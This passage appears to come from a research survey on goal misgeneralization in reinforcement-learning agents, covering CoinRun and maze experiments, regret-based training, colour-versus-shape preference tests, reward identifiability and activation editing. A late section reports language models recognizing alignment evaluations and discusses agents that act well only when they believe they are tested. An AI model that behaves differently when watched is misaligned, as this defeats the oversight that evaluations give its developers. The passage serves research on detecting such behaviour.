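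| Maze with cheese | The cheese and the upper right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The color yellow and the shape of a line | A yellow gem and a red line replaced the yellow line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | Keys outnumbered chests by two to one, instead of the reverse | Collected keys it didn't need |

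The 89% comes from 102 cases and leaves out mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

In the keys and chests game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, almost every key is worth collecting. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display, which show what it has already collected.

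An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. The agent missed real coins slightly less often than invisible ones, even when it had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. The coin therefore apparently had some influence on the agent's behavior.

Changing the training levels had a much larger effect. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, but the agent kept relying on location until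 that region was quite large.

Running to the end of a CoinRun level also fits more than one rule, because the agent might be heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was doing by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases.

The agent was trained with a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through it. In 950 images from different stages of a level, adding or removing the coin did not discernibly change the estimates. The critic seems to have learned to associate the wall with reward, while the policy learned to move right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

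Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains agents whose policies are decision trees, made of if-then conditions, and presents a case study on using these trees to detect goal misgeneralization.

### How to check that the agent is still competent

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Reaching the end of the test levels is evidence that the agent stays competent in the test, which their capability score alone doesn't provide because they measured it on levels like those in training. In a presentation of the work, they give an example of a capability failure, in which changing the contrast of the images makes the agent act incompetently.

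They also propose a formal criterion. Let *τ* be the path that an agent takes. One can calculate how probable *τ* would be if the agent were pursuing some goal *R*, and how probable it would be under a fixed rule *d* that maps observations to actions without any goal. Averaging over all the goals and rules under consideration gives

*p*_goal(*τ*) = the sum over *R* of *p*(*τ* | *R*) × *p*(*R*)

*p*_rule(*τ*) = the sum over *d* of *p*(*τ* | *d*) × *p*(*d*).

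Langosco and colleagues say a policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the test is low and *p*_goal is greater than *p*_rule on average. They checked the formula on a small grid, where paths that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. Because they scripted all of these paths, the check shows that the formula can work, but not that it works on trained agents. They also acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never specify how low a "low" reward must be.

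### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal counterpart to the conflict input. Let *V*(*π*; *θ*) be the return of policy *π* in level *θ*, which is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each goal has its own reward function, so the same policy can have a high return under a proxy goal and a low one under the intended goal.

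- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner. The level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner. It is also non-distinguishing if every shortest path to the corner crosses the cheese, because an agent heading for the corner then collects the cheese as quickly as possible. Moving the cheese out of the corner therefore does not always separate the two goals.

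In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, the share of levels that are *C*-distinguishing rises from *α* in training to *β* in deployment. The remaining levels in both are non-distinguishing. The danger is greatest when *α* is near 0 and *β* is near 1. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar concept, "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals lead to the same behavior in training but not elsewhere.

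In their main result, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two training objectives. One is ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average return over the training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average. A policy that always goes to the corner can meet this condition, because it loses at most 1 point in 1% of the levels. If every deployment level is distinguishing with *C* = 0.5, the same policy may fall more than 0.5 short. More generally, when *α* is no larger than the tolerance, some policy that is good enough for training pursues the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than *βC*. The theorem shows that the objective allows this policy, not that training will find it.

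The alternative is to minimize regret in the worst case, where

regret of *π* in *θ* = the best possible return in *θ* − *V*(*π*; *θ*).

An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy's regret is highest, and training tries to minimize that regret. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. Any policy within a tolerance *ε* of this ideal has a regret of at most *ε* on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This resembles group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, but it does not require labeling the levels by type.

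Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three small grid games. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training misgeneralized unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of keys and chests, but only 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

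Regret-based training worked in the corner game when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which edited levels and was given the best possible return in each, worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But this return is rarely known in practice, and when the same method had to estimate it in keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels and that the agent can train on them. These are strong assumptions if nobody has thought of the proxy.

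### Color, shape and the red channel

In the yellow gem experiment, the agent appeared to prefer color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to examine this preference (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

They first found an artifact in the original test. The agent sees a shrunken version of each image, and the shrinking made lines invisible about 50% of the time but gems only about 20%. An agent with no preference would therefore have found the gem more often. They redrew the objects so both were always visible, removed dead ends from the mazes so neither object could block the way to the other, and ended each episode when the agent reached either one.

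They measured competence by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so choosing one object in 80% of episodes was the strongest preference they could expect to observe.

Most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the line when the researchers changed it from red to green. The 100 agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

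The explanation seems to lie in how images encode color. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is red plus green. An agent could therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. If it used only the green values, a red line would be hard to detect, while a green line would look much like the yellow one. A single rule about the green channel could therefore produce what looks like a preference for shape in one test and for color in another.

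Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with agents trained on black backgrounds. Those that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Something else must explain the rest. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have used shape as well.

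### Brown and Young's preference tests

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested each agent on many pairs of objects instead of one or two. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

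They trained one agent for each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis used these 96 copies and the 12 original agents, 108 in total.

The test objects also included one new color and two new shapes, for a total of four colors and six shapes. These make 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 in all. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or "neither" if it reached no object within 200 steps.

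They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system from chess that gives each player a number. If objects A and B have scores *V*_A and *V*_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 400 means 91%. "Neither" counts as a competitor with a score of 0, so the agent usually leaves alone an object with a negative score. Most objects had negative scores.

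To test whether one score per object is enough, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 89.7% figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the agent's choices (ignoring "neither") differed by less than 10 percentage points.

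The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. If an agent preferred A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C. This consistency makes their behavior easier to predict, but a simple reaction to colors and shapes could also produce it.

Brown and Young compared features by averaging the scores of all objects that shared each feature. Shape tended to outweigh color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

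The first stage of training affected agents' preferences even after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. For an agent already trained on a red diamond, red was enough to find a red cross. After training on the cross, this agent valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

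Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It gives each object a value that depends on its features, and training on a goal *g* also raises the value of objects similar to *g*. Starting from values of zero, the model predicts

value of object *o* / value of *g* = *s*(*o*, *g*) / *s*(*g*, *g*),

where *s* adds up the fitted similarities between every feature of one object and every feature of the other. From the published similarities, one can calculate what the model predicts after a single stage of training:

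| Training goal | Value of an object with the same shape, in blue | Value of a red plus |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% of the goal's value | 29% of the goal's value |
| Red diamond | 42% of the goal's value | 73% of the goal's value |

The model's predictions match the behavior of the two agents described above. Across all the agents, it predicted the direction of 88% of choices, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87% for a version that ignored the order of the stages. What an agent trained on therefore mattered much more than the order.

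Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, but any single example, such as the blue diamond, remains uncertain. Their agents relied on shape more than Ramanauskas and Şimşek's apparently did. The two studies used different networks, images and objects, so neither supports a general claim about whether agents prefer color or shape.

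### Matching the classifier tests to agents

Each of the main designs for classifiers has a counterpart for agents.

| Test for classifiers | Counterpart for agents | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict image | A level with two objects, each sharing one feature with the training goal | Which object the agent reaches first, or neither |
| Contrast set | Levels that are identical except for one object or its position | Whether the agent succeeds in every version |
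| Background swap | The same layout and objects with different scenery | How much the agent's success changes |
| Table of groups | Types of level, such as distinguishing and non-distinguishing | The return on each type, especially the lowest |

The yellow gem test and all of Brown and Young's tests are two-object levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used something close to a contrast set, testing agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but with the cheese in different places. They mapped the average return for each cheese position. Requiring success on all 122 levels, as contrast consistency would, is probably too strict to be useful here. The map shows where the agent fails, for example only when the cheese is far from the corner. They also scored distinguishing levels separately, which corresponds to reporting results by group. As with Waterbirds, an average over the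 training mixture would hide failures on these rare levels.

None of these experiments includes a close match for the background swap. Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones, but trained new agents on the black backgrounds. To test whether an existing agent relies on scenery, researchers would have to change the scenery only during testing and compare the result with that of an equally unfamiliar change that keeps the suspected cue.

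Conflict tests are also harder to score for agents than for classifiers. A classifier receives the whole conflict input at once, but what an agent encounters depends on how it moves. It may touch one object on the way to another, or get stuck before reaching either.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers train three agents to reach a red ball, changing only the random seed. They want the agents to seek balls, but suspect that the agents have learned to seek red things. They build 100 test mazes, each with a red cube and a green ball, and a second version of each maze with the two objects swapped. They also run control tests with one object missing or invisible. All the numbers below are invented.

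| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the red cube first | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Reaches the green ball first | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Reaches neither | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Preference for the cube, ignoring "neither" | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Pairs of mazes: cube first in both versions | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Pairs of mazes: same place first in both versions | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| Cube visible, ball invisible: crosses the ball's place first | 20% | 20% | 10% |
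| Only the cube present: reaches it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Only the ball present: reaches it | 95% | 100% | 10% |
| Only an invisible ball present: reaches its place | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Paired scoring shows that Agent 2's choice depends on location. The agent goes to the same place in every pair, whereas an agent choosing at random would do so in only about half of them. Agent 2 might go to the nearest object, for instance. The pooled rates alone could not show this, because random choice would also produce an even split.

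**An artifact-matched control** shows that Agent 1 crosses the ball's place just as often when the ball is invisible, so the 20% of episodes in which it reaches the ball first are probably accidents on the way to the cube. The paired mazes, which swap the ball and the cube, fit this explanation. If the ball is on the way to the cube in one version, the cube is in that same place in the other, so the agent touches that place first in both. Each such pair contains one accident, so accidents in 20% of episodes would affect 40% of the pairs, as the table shows. Agent 1's preference for the cube is as strong as this test can measure.

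**Sensitivity** separates Agents 1 and 3, which both have a preference of 80%. Agent 1 nearly always reaches the green ball when it is the only object, so it can find the ball but chooses the cube when both are present. Agent 3 reaches a visible ball no more often than an invisible one, so it shows no sign of responding to the green ball, and it often fails to reach the cube too. Calling its 80% a preference for color over shape would be misleading. Even Agent 1 might just approach any object when nothing in the maze is red. A green cube on its own, which shares neither feature with the training goal, would test this.

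**Training with several seeds** shows how far a result applies beyond one agent. Researchers who trained only Agent 1 might have concluded that this training procedure teaches agents to seek red things. The three agents' average preference is 70%, which doesn't describe any of them. Testing Agent 1 on thousands more mazes would measure its preference more precisely, but wouldn't show what an agent trained with another seed would prefer.

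Three seeds are also too few to detect rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one training run in 500 produces such an agent, researchers would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

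## Why evidence about features does not settle what an agent is pursuing

Suppose an agent in a small maze walks to a red cross and doesn't touch a blue ring. As in Brown and Young's mazes, an episode ends when the agent touches an object or runs out of time. We can run the agent in any maze, but we don't know which object its developers trained it to reach.

This choice has at least six possible explanations, and they predict different behavior in other mazes. In the table, "wants" means that the agent's behavior tends to bring it to something, whatever goes on inside the network.

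| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It wants crosses | Offer a blue cross and a red ring | It goes to the blue cross |
| It wants red things | Offer a blue cross and a red ring | It goes to the red ring |
| It mistakes the cross for its training target, such as a red plus | Offer a red cross and a red plus, first in the usual small drawings and then in clearer ones | It chooses evenly between the small drawings but picks the plus when they are clearer |
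| The ring is harder to reach | Swap the two objects, then place them at equal distances | It goes to the ring after the swap and has no preference at equal distances |
| It follows a learned route | Remove both objects | It walks the same way |
| It uses the cross to get something else | Let the episode continue, then make crosses useless for whatever comes next | It moves on to something else, and ignores crosses once they are useless |

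Several explanations can be true at once, and some results would still be ambiguous. If the agent chooses the cross and the plus equally often, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may have no preference between them. Brown and Young draw each object in a square of only 16 × 16 pixels, so confusion is plausible. A probe could test whether the network's activations encode the difference. If they do, confusion is a less likely explanation, although the agent may not use what the network encodes.

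A choice between two objects shows only which one the agent prefers. An agent drawn to crosses and an agent that avoids rings would both end up at the cross. To tell these agents apart, we could put each in a maze with only a ring. An agent that avoids rings should let the time run out, while one that just prefers crosses might go to the ring.

### Why actions are harder to interpret than a classifier's answers

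In a shape-texture hybrid, each cue corresponds to one answer, but a single action can fit several goals. A step to the right could be the start of a path to the cross, the ring or the right-hand wall, and even a complete path to the cross fits every goal for which that path is a good one.

Two outcomes in the same maze can also differ in how much evidence they give about an agent's goal. In the non-distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues where the cheese lies on every shortest path to the corner, an agent that runs directly to the corner could be pursuing either the cheese or the corner. But if the episode continues after the cheese is collected, a competent agent that stops there is not pursuing the corner.

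**Paired episodes diverge.** When researchers run an agent in two versions of a maze, the first move that differs between the runs changes what the agent observes next, which can change all its later moves. Many policies also choose moves partly at random. Suppose an agent has two possible moves at each step and takes its preferred one 95% of the time. If we run it twice in the same maze, the runs make the same move at a given step with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. About 14% of such pairs would still be identical after 20 steps.

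If researchers recolor the ring and the agent takes a different path, the new color may not be the cause, because two runs in an unchanged maze can also differ. Researchers need to measure how often that happens and compare. They can also avoid the problem of diverging runs by comparing the network's action probabilities at a single position. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does this at "decision squares", where the paths to two possible targets separate. However, this comparison covers only one decision and doesn't show where the agent ends up.

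**Failure may come from lost skill.** An agent that never reaches the ring may be unable to find rings, or it may not be pursuing them. The skill is hard to measure separately because the agent shows it only when it tries to reach a ring. One option is to train the agent briefly with a reward for reaching rings, much like inoculation by fine-tuning. If it succeeds after a few episodes, it could probably already navigate and lacked only a reason to go to the ring. If it needs as much training as a new agent, it probably lacked the skill. This evidence about the original agent is indirect because the extra training changes the network.

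**Means and ends can look the same.** An agent that wants the cross walks to it, and so does an agent that wants something the cross unlocks. If the episode ends there, the two agents behave identically. For example, if a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay, a cross worth 1 that unlocks nothing is about as attractive as a cross worth nothing in itself that opens a chest worth 1.11 one step later.

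Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard this as the basic difficulty of inferring rewards from actions, since each action reflects both its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to. They note that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume that the agent is myopic, meaning that it values each step for its own sake. Such a method would infer in both cases that the agent wants the cross.

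Longer episodes help only if they include situations where the means no longer serves the end. In the keys-and-chests game, half of the keys were useless. The agent still collected the useless keys, so it was not treating keys purely as a means to open chests, although it may have started collecting keys for that reason in training.

**Following a cue need not involve planning.** An agent could reach the red cross in many mazes by following a rule such as "move toward the reddest part of the picture", without representing any outcome. One way to test for such a rule is to use a maze where the only path to the cross starts by leading away from it. An agent following the rule would get stuck against a wall, while an agent that plans could go around. But training on thousands of mazes could also produce a more elaborate set of reactions that handles detours, so passing this test does not prove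 that the agent plans.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions, while other work deals with shortcut policies. In the maze, a shortcut reward function would favor reaching anything red, and a shortcut policy would be the rule about the reddest part of the picture. The two can produce the same movements until a detour or something else makes the rule fail.

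### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, but many reward functions remain possible even when the behavior is completely known. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call this problem degeneracy and describe the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

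Cao and colleagues give two extreme examples of rewards that are consistent with any behavior. If the reward is the same everywhere, all actions are equally good, so any behavior is optimal. The reward could also be positive for exactly the action the agent takes in each state and zero for every other action, which makes whatever the agent does optimal.

Other alternatives look more like ordinary goals. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*. Let *γ* be the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Now choose any function *Φ* that assigns a number to each state, as long as it assigns 0 to states that end the episode. *Potential-based shaping* replaces the reward with

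*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γΦ*(*s′*) − *Φ*(*s*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one. To see why, follow the agent through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The shaping terms add this to its discounted total:

[*γΦ*(*s*₁) − *Φ*(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γΦ*(*s*₂) − *Φ*(*s*₁)] + *γ*²[*γΦ*(*s*₃) − *Φ*(*s*₂)] + …

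The term *γΦ*(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does *γ*²*Φ*(*s*₂), and so does every later term except the last. After *T* steps, the sum is

*γ*ᵀ*Φ*(*s*_T) − *Φ*(*s*₀).

If the episode ends at step *T*, then *Φ*(*s*_T) is 0. If it never ends, *γ*ᵀ shrinks toward 0 and takes that term with it, assuming that the environment has finitely many states. Either way, shaping changes the total by −*Φ*(*s*₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every policy's expected return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. ∎

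For example, let *Φ* be 1 in a certain doorway and 0 everywhere else, with *γ* = 0.9. The agent gains 0.9 when it enters the doorway and loses 1 when it leaves. If it leaves at the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, which cancels the gain. If it waits, it loses 0.1 per step, which offsets the benefit of postponing the loss of 1. The agent is rewarded for entering the doorway and penalized for leaving it, but its optimal behavior is the same as it would be without these rewards and penalties.

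Extra rewards that don't cancel out can greatly change behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper, quotes an experiment in which the designers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding toward its goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

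Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment. Within a single known environment, many more rewards fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. Assign any number *Ψ*(*s*) to each state, then choose rewards so that the expected value of

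*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γΨ*(*s′*)

equals *Ψ*(*s*) for every optimal action and is lower for every other action. Any reward that meets this condition has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and no other reward does.

An agent's rewards can remain undetermined even if we know its policy exactly. Cao and colleagues analyze agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, and so take better actions more often but not always. These agents' choices reveal more than those of an agent that always takes the best action, because how often they take each action indicates how much better one is than another. Suppose such an agent moves through a maze with 50 open squares and four possible moves in each. If each move in each square has its own reward, there are 200 unknown rewards. The policy consists of four probabilities per square that add up to 1, so it gives only 150 independent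 numbers, which leaves 50 rewards undetermined, one per square.

### What new environments can rule out

Observing the agent in further mazes removes some of this ambiguity, provided that its reward stays the same.

| Rival account of the agent's reward | What could rule it out |
|---|---|
| It gets a reward for making the observed moves in the observed squares | A new layout in which those moves lead somewhere else |
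| It would get a reward for a move that was impossible in the first maze | A maze in which that move is possible |
| Its reward includes a shaping term | A different discount rate, or an episode that ends in a different place |
| All its rewards are twice as large | Nothing, if it always takes the best action |
| Its reward is the same everywhere | Nothing, unless we assume that it sometimes takes each of the equally good actions |

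A new layout cannot by itself reveal a shaping term. In the doorway example, the gain from entering and the loss from leaving cancel wherever the doorway is. But if an agent with a discount rate of 0.5 received the same rewards, each quick pass through the doorway would bring a net gain of 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5), and the agent might make detours to collect it. If the episode ended in the doorway, the agent would gain 0.9 without incurring the loss from leaving.

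Cao and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for their partly random agents. If two environments differ enough in their discount rates or in where actions lead, observing the policy in both determines the reward up to an added constant. A new layout can be enough because they assume the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Under that assumption, an agent that earned 0.9 for moving right into a doorway would still earn 0.9 for the same move after someone blocked the doorway, and it would keep walking into the obstruction.

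If the reward depends only on the state, an observer who can choose any environment may not need many. Amin and Singh (2016) give an algorithm in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which better-chosen environments can remove. In a simple maze, their algorithm did much better than methods that observed a single environment.

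More data from the same environment can't replace new environments. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions lead to different places in deployment than they did during observation, rewards that fit the observations equally well can imply almost anything about the changed situations. Their result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads. Langosco and colleagues' test with the passable wall in CoinRun was informative because it made a previously impossible move possible.

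These theorems are hard to apply to a trained network because they assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment, or makes mistakes of a known kind. A network trained in one set of mazes has no opportunity to learn the best policy for a new one, and it may have no information that an episode now ends in the doorway. An observer who treats its wrong turns as optimal will infer the wrong reward.

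The theorems also assume that the environments share the same states. If the reward could be different for every picture the agent sees, we couldn't use its behavior in one maze to infer the reward in another, and we could never rule out a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Researchers therefore have to restrict the goals they consider, for instance to those that depend only on an object's color and shape. This restriction makes the inference possible, but researchers choose it rather than derive it from the agent's behavior.

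### Editing a maze agent's activations

Examining a network's internals provides evidence unavailable from its behavior. Mini and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region.

They first looked at its behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so the layout influenced which target it pursued. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that considered only the number of steps to the cheese should not respond to straight-line distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to attract this agent. Networks trained with other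 cheese regions mostly behaved the same way.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the agent's movements, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and recorded the agent's most likely move at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

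The 11% controls for artifacts of mixing activations from two mazes, because both replacements do this. The 29-point difference therefore suggests that the network uses the cheese's position recorded in these channels, rather than merely encoding it. The channels also seem to carry other information that affects the agent's moves, since replacing them had an effect even when the cheese's position was the same.

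The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often walked toward the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also removed the cheese, chose each square in turn as the target, and calculated the average probability per step of taking the direct path there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top right corner.

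Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If these edits simply strengthened or weakened a desire, we might expect them to work in both directions.

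The agent was probably not following a fixed route to the cheese, because changing the recorded position changed where it went. The experiments also identify part of the mechanism, which researchers could not have done by only moving the cheese and watching the agent. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but they report that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. The channels might therefore record where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine how the agent responds. An agent could use such a signal whether it wants cheese, uses cheese as a means to something else, or automatically approaches it.

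The large activation may also be one the network would not normally produce, since the researchers chose its size by trying values on one maze. This is less of a concern for the replaced activations because each set came from an ordinary maze, although the combination may be unusual.

For the agent that walked to the red cross, a similar experiment could help test two of the explanations. If the same channels respond equally to a red cross and a red plus, and no other part of the network distinguishes them, the agent is probably confusing the two. If changing the recorded position of the cross redirects the agent, it isn't following a fixed route. Neither result would show whether the agent is pursuing the cross for its own sake.

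### When an agent can recognize a test

A conflict test usually looks different from training. A maze with two objects is unusual for an agent that trained with one, so the agent's choice may be a response to the unusual situation. Language-model agents can have a more specific version of this problem, because they may recognize that someone is evaluating them.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, could recognize tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models were better at detecting evaluations, and that the improvement followed a regular mathematical curve.

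*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. In each model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Given one random prompt of each kind, it would pick out the evaluation prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that models encode a difference, but not that they act on it. A probe could also be detecting something else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, such as their format. To find out whether behavior changes, researchers would have to vary only the signs that the task is a test, check that these edits don't otherwise change the task, and compare what the agent does.

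If an agent does behave differently when it recognizes a test, adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal its goal. An agent that always pursues the intended goal and one that pursues it only when it believes someone is testing it will behave the same way in every test they recognize, however well the test separates color from shape or means from ends. Only situations that the agents take for real use could distinguish them.

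### Predicting behavior without a unique goal

A goal attribution can be useful for prediction even if other goals fit the same behavior. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity in a reward is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer for that purpose. Someone predicting which object the agent will reach in a similar maze can ignore the doorway reward, since it never changes the prediction.

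Brown and Young's work supports this reply. Each of their networks has 4.8 million parameters, but their model of how training shapes preferences uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. Their model is not unique either. Different versions of its main table of numbers would make identical predictions, so they fixed the table's form to select one.

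Attributing a goal to an agent reliably predicts its behavior only where the rival goals would lead to the same behavior. An agent that wants crosses and an agent that wants what crosses unlock will act the same way until someone changes what crosses unlock. A high success rate in mazes where touching a cross ends the episode is therefore no evidence about how the agent will behave in mazes where touching a cross opens a door. The useful claim is narrower than "the agent wants crosses". For example, it might be that the agent prefers crosses to rings in mazes of this size, when both are visible and the episode ends at the first object it reaches.

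To extend the claim to a new setting, researchers can list the goals that still fit and compare what each one predicts there. If the predictions agree, it doesn't matter which goal is correct. If they differ, the new setting is a good test, as long as it is safe to run. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a version of this approach in which the learner chooses a sequence of environments for a human expert to act in. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to narrow down the reward and aims to generalize to new tasks. Both methods can separate only the rewards under consideration, so if nobody has thought of the cross as a key, neither the list of goals nor the choice of environments will account for that possibility.
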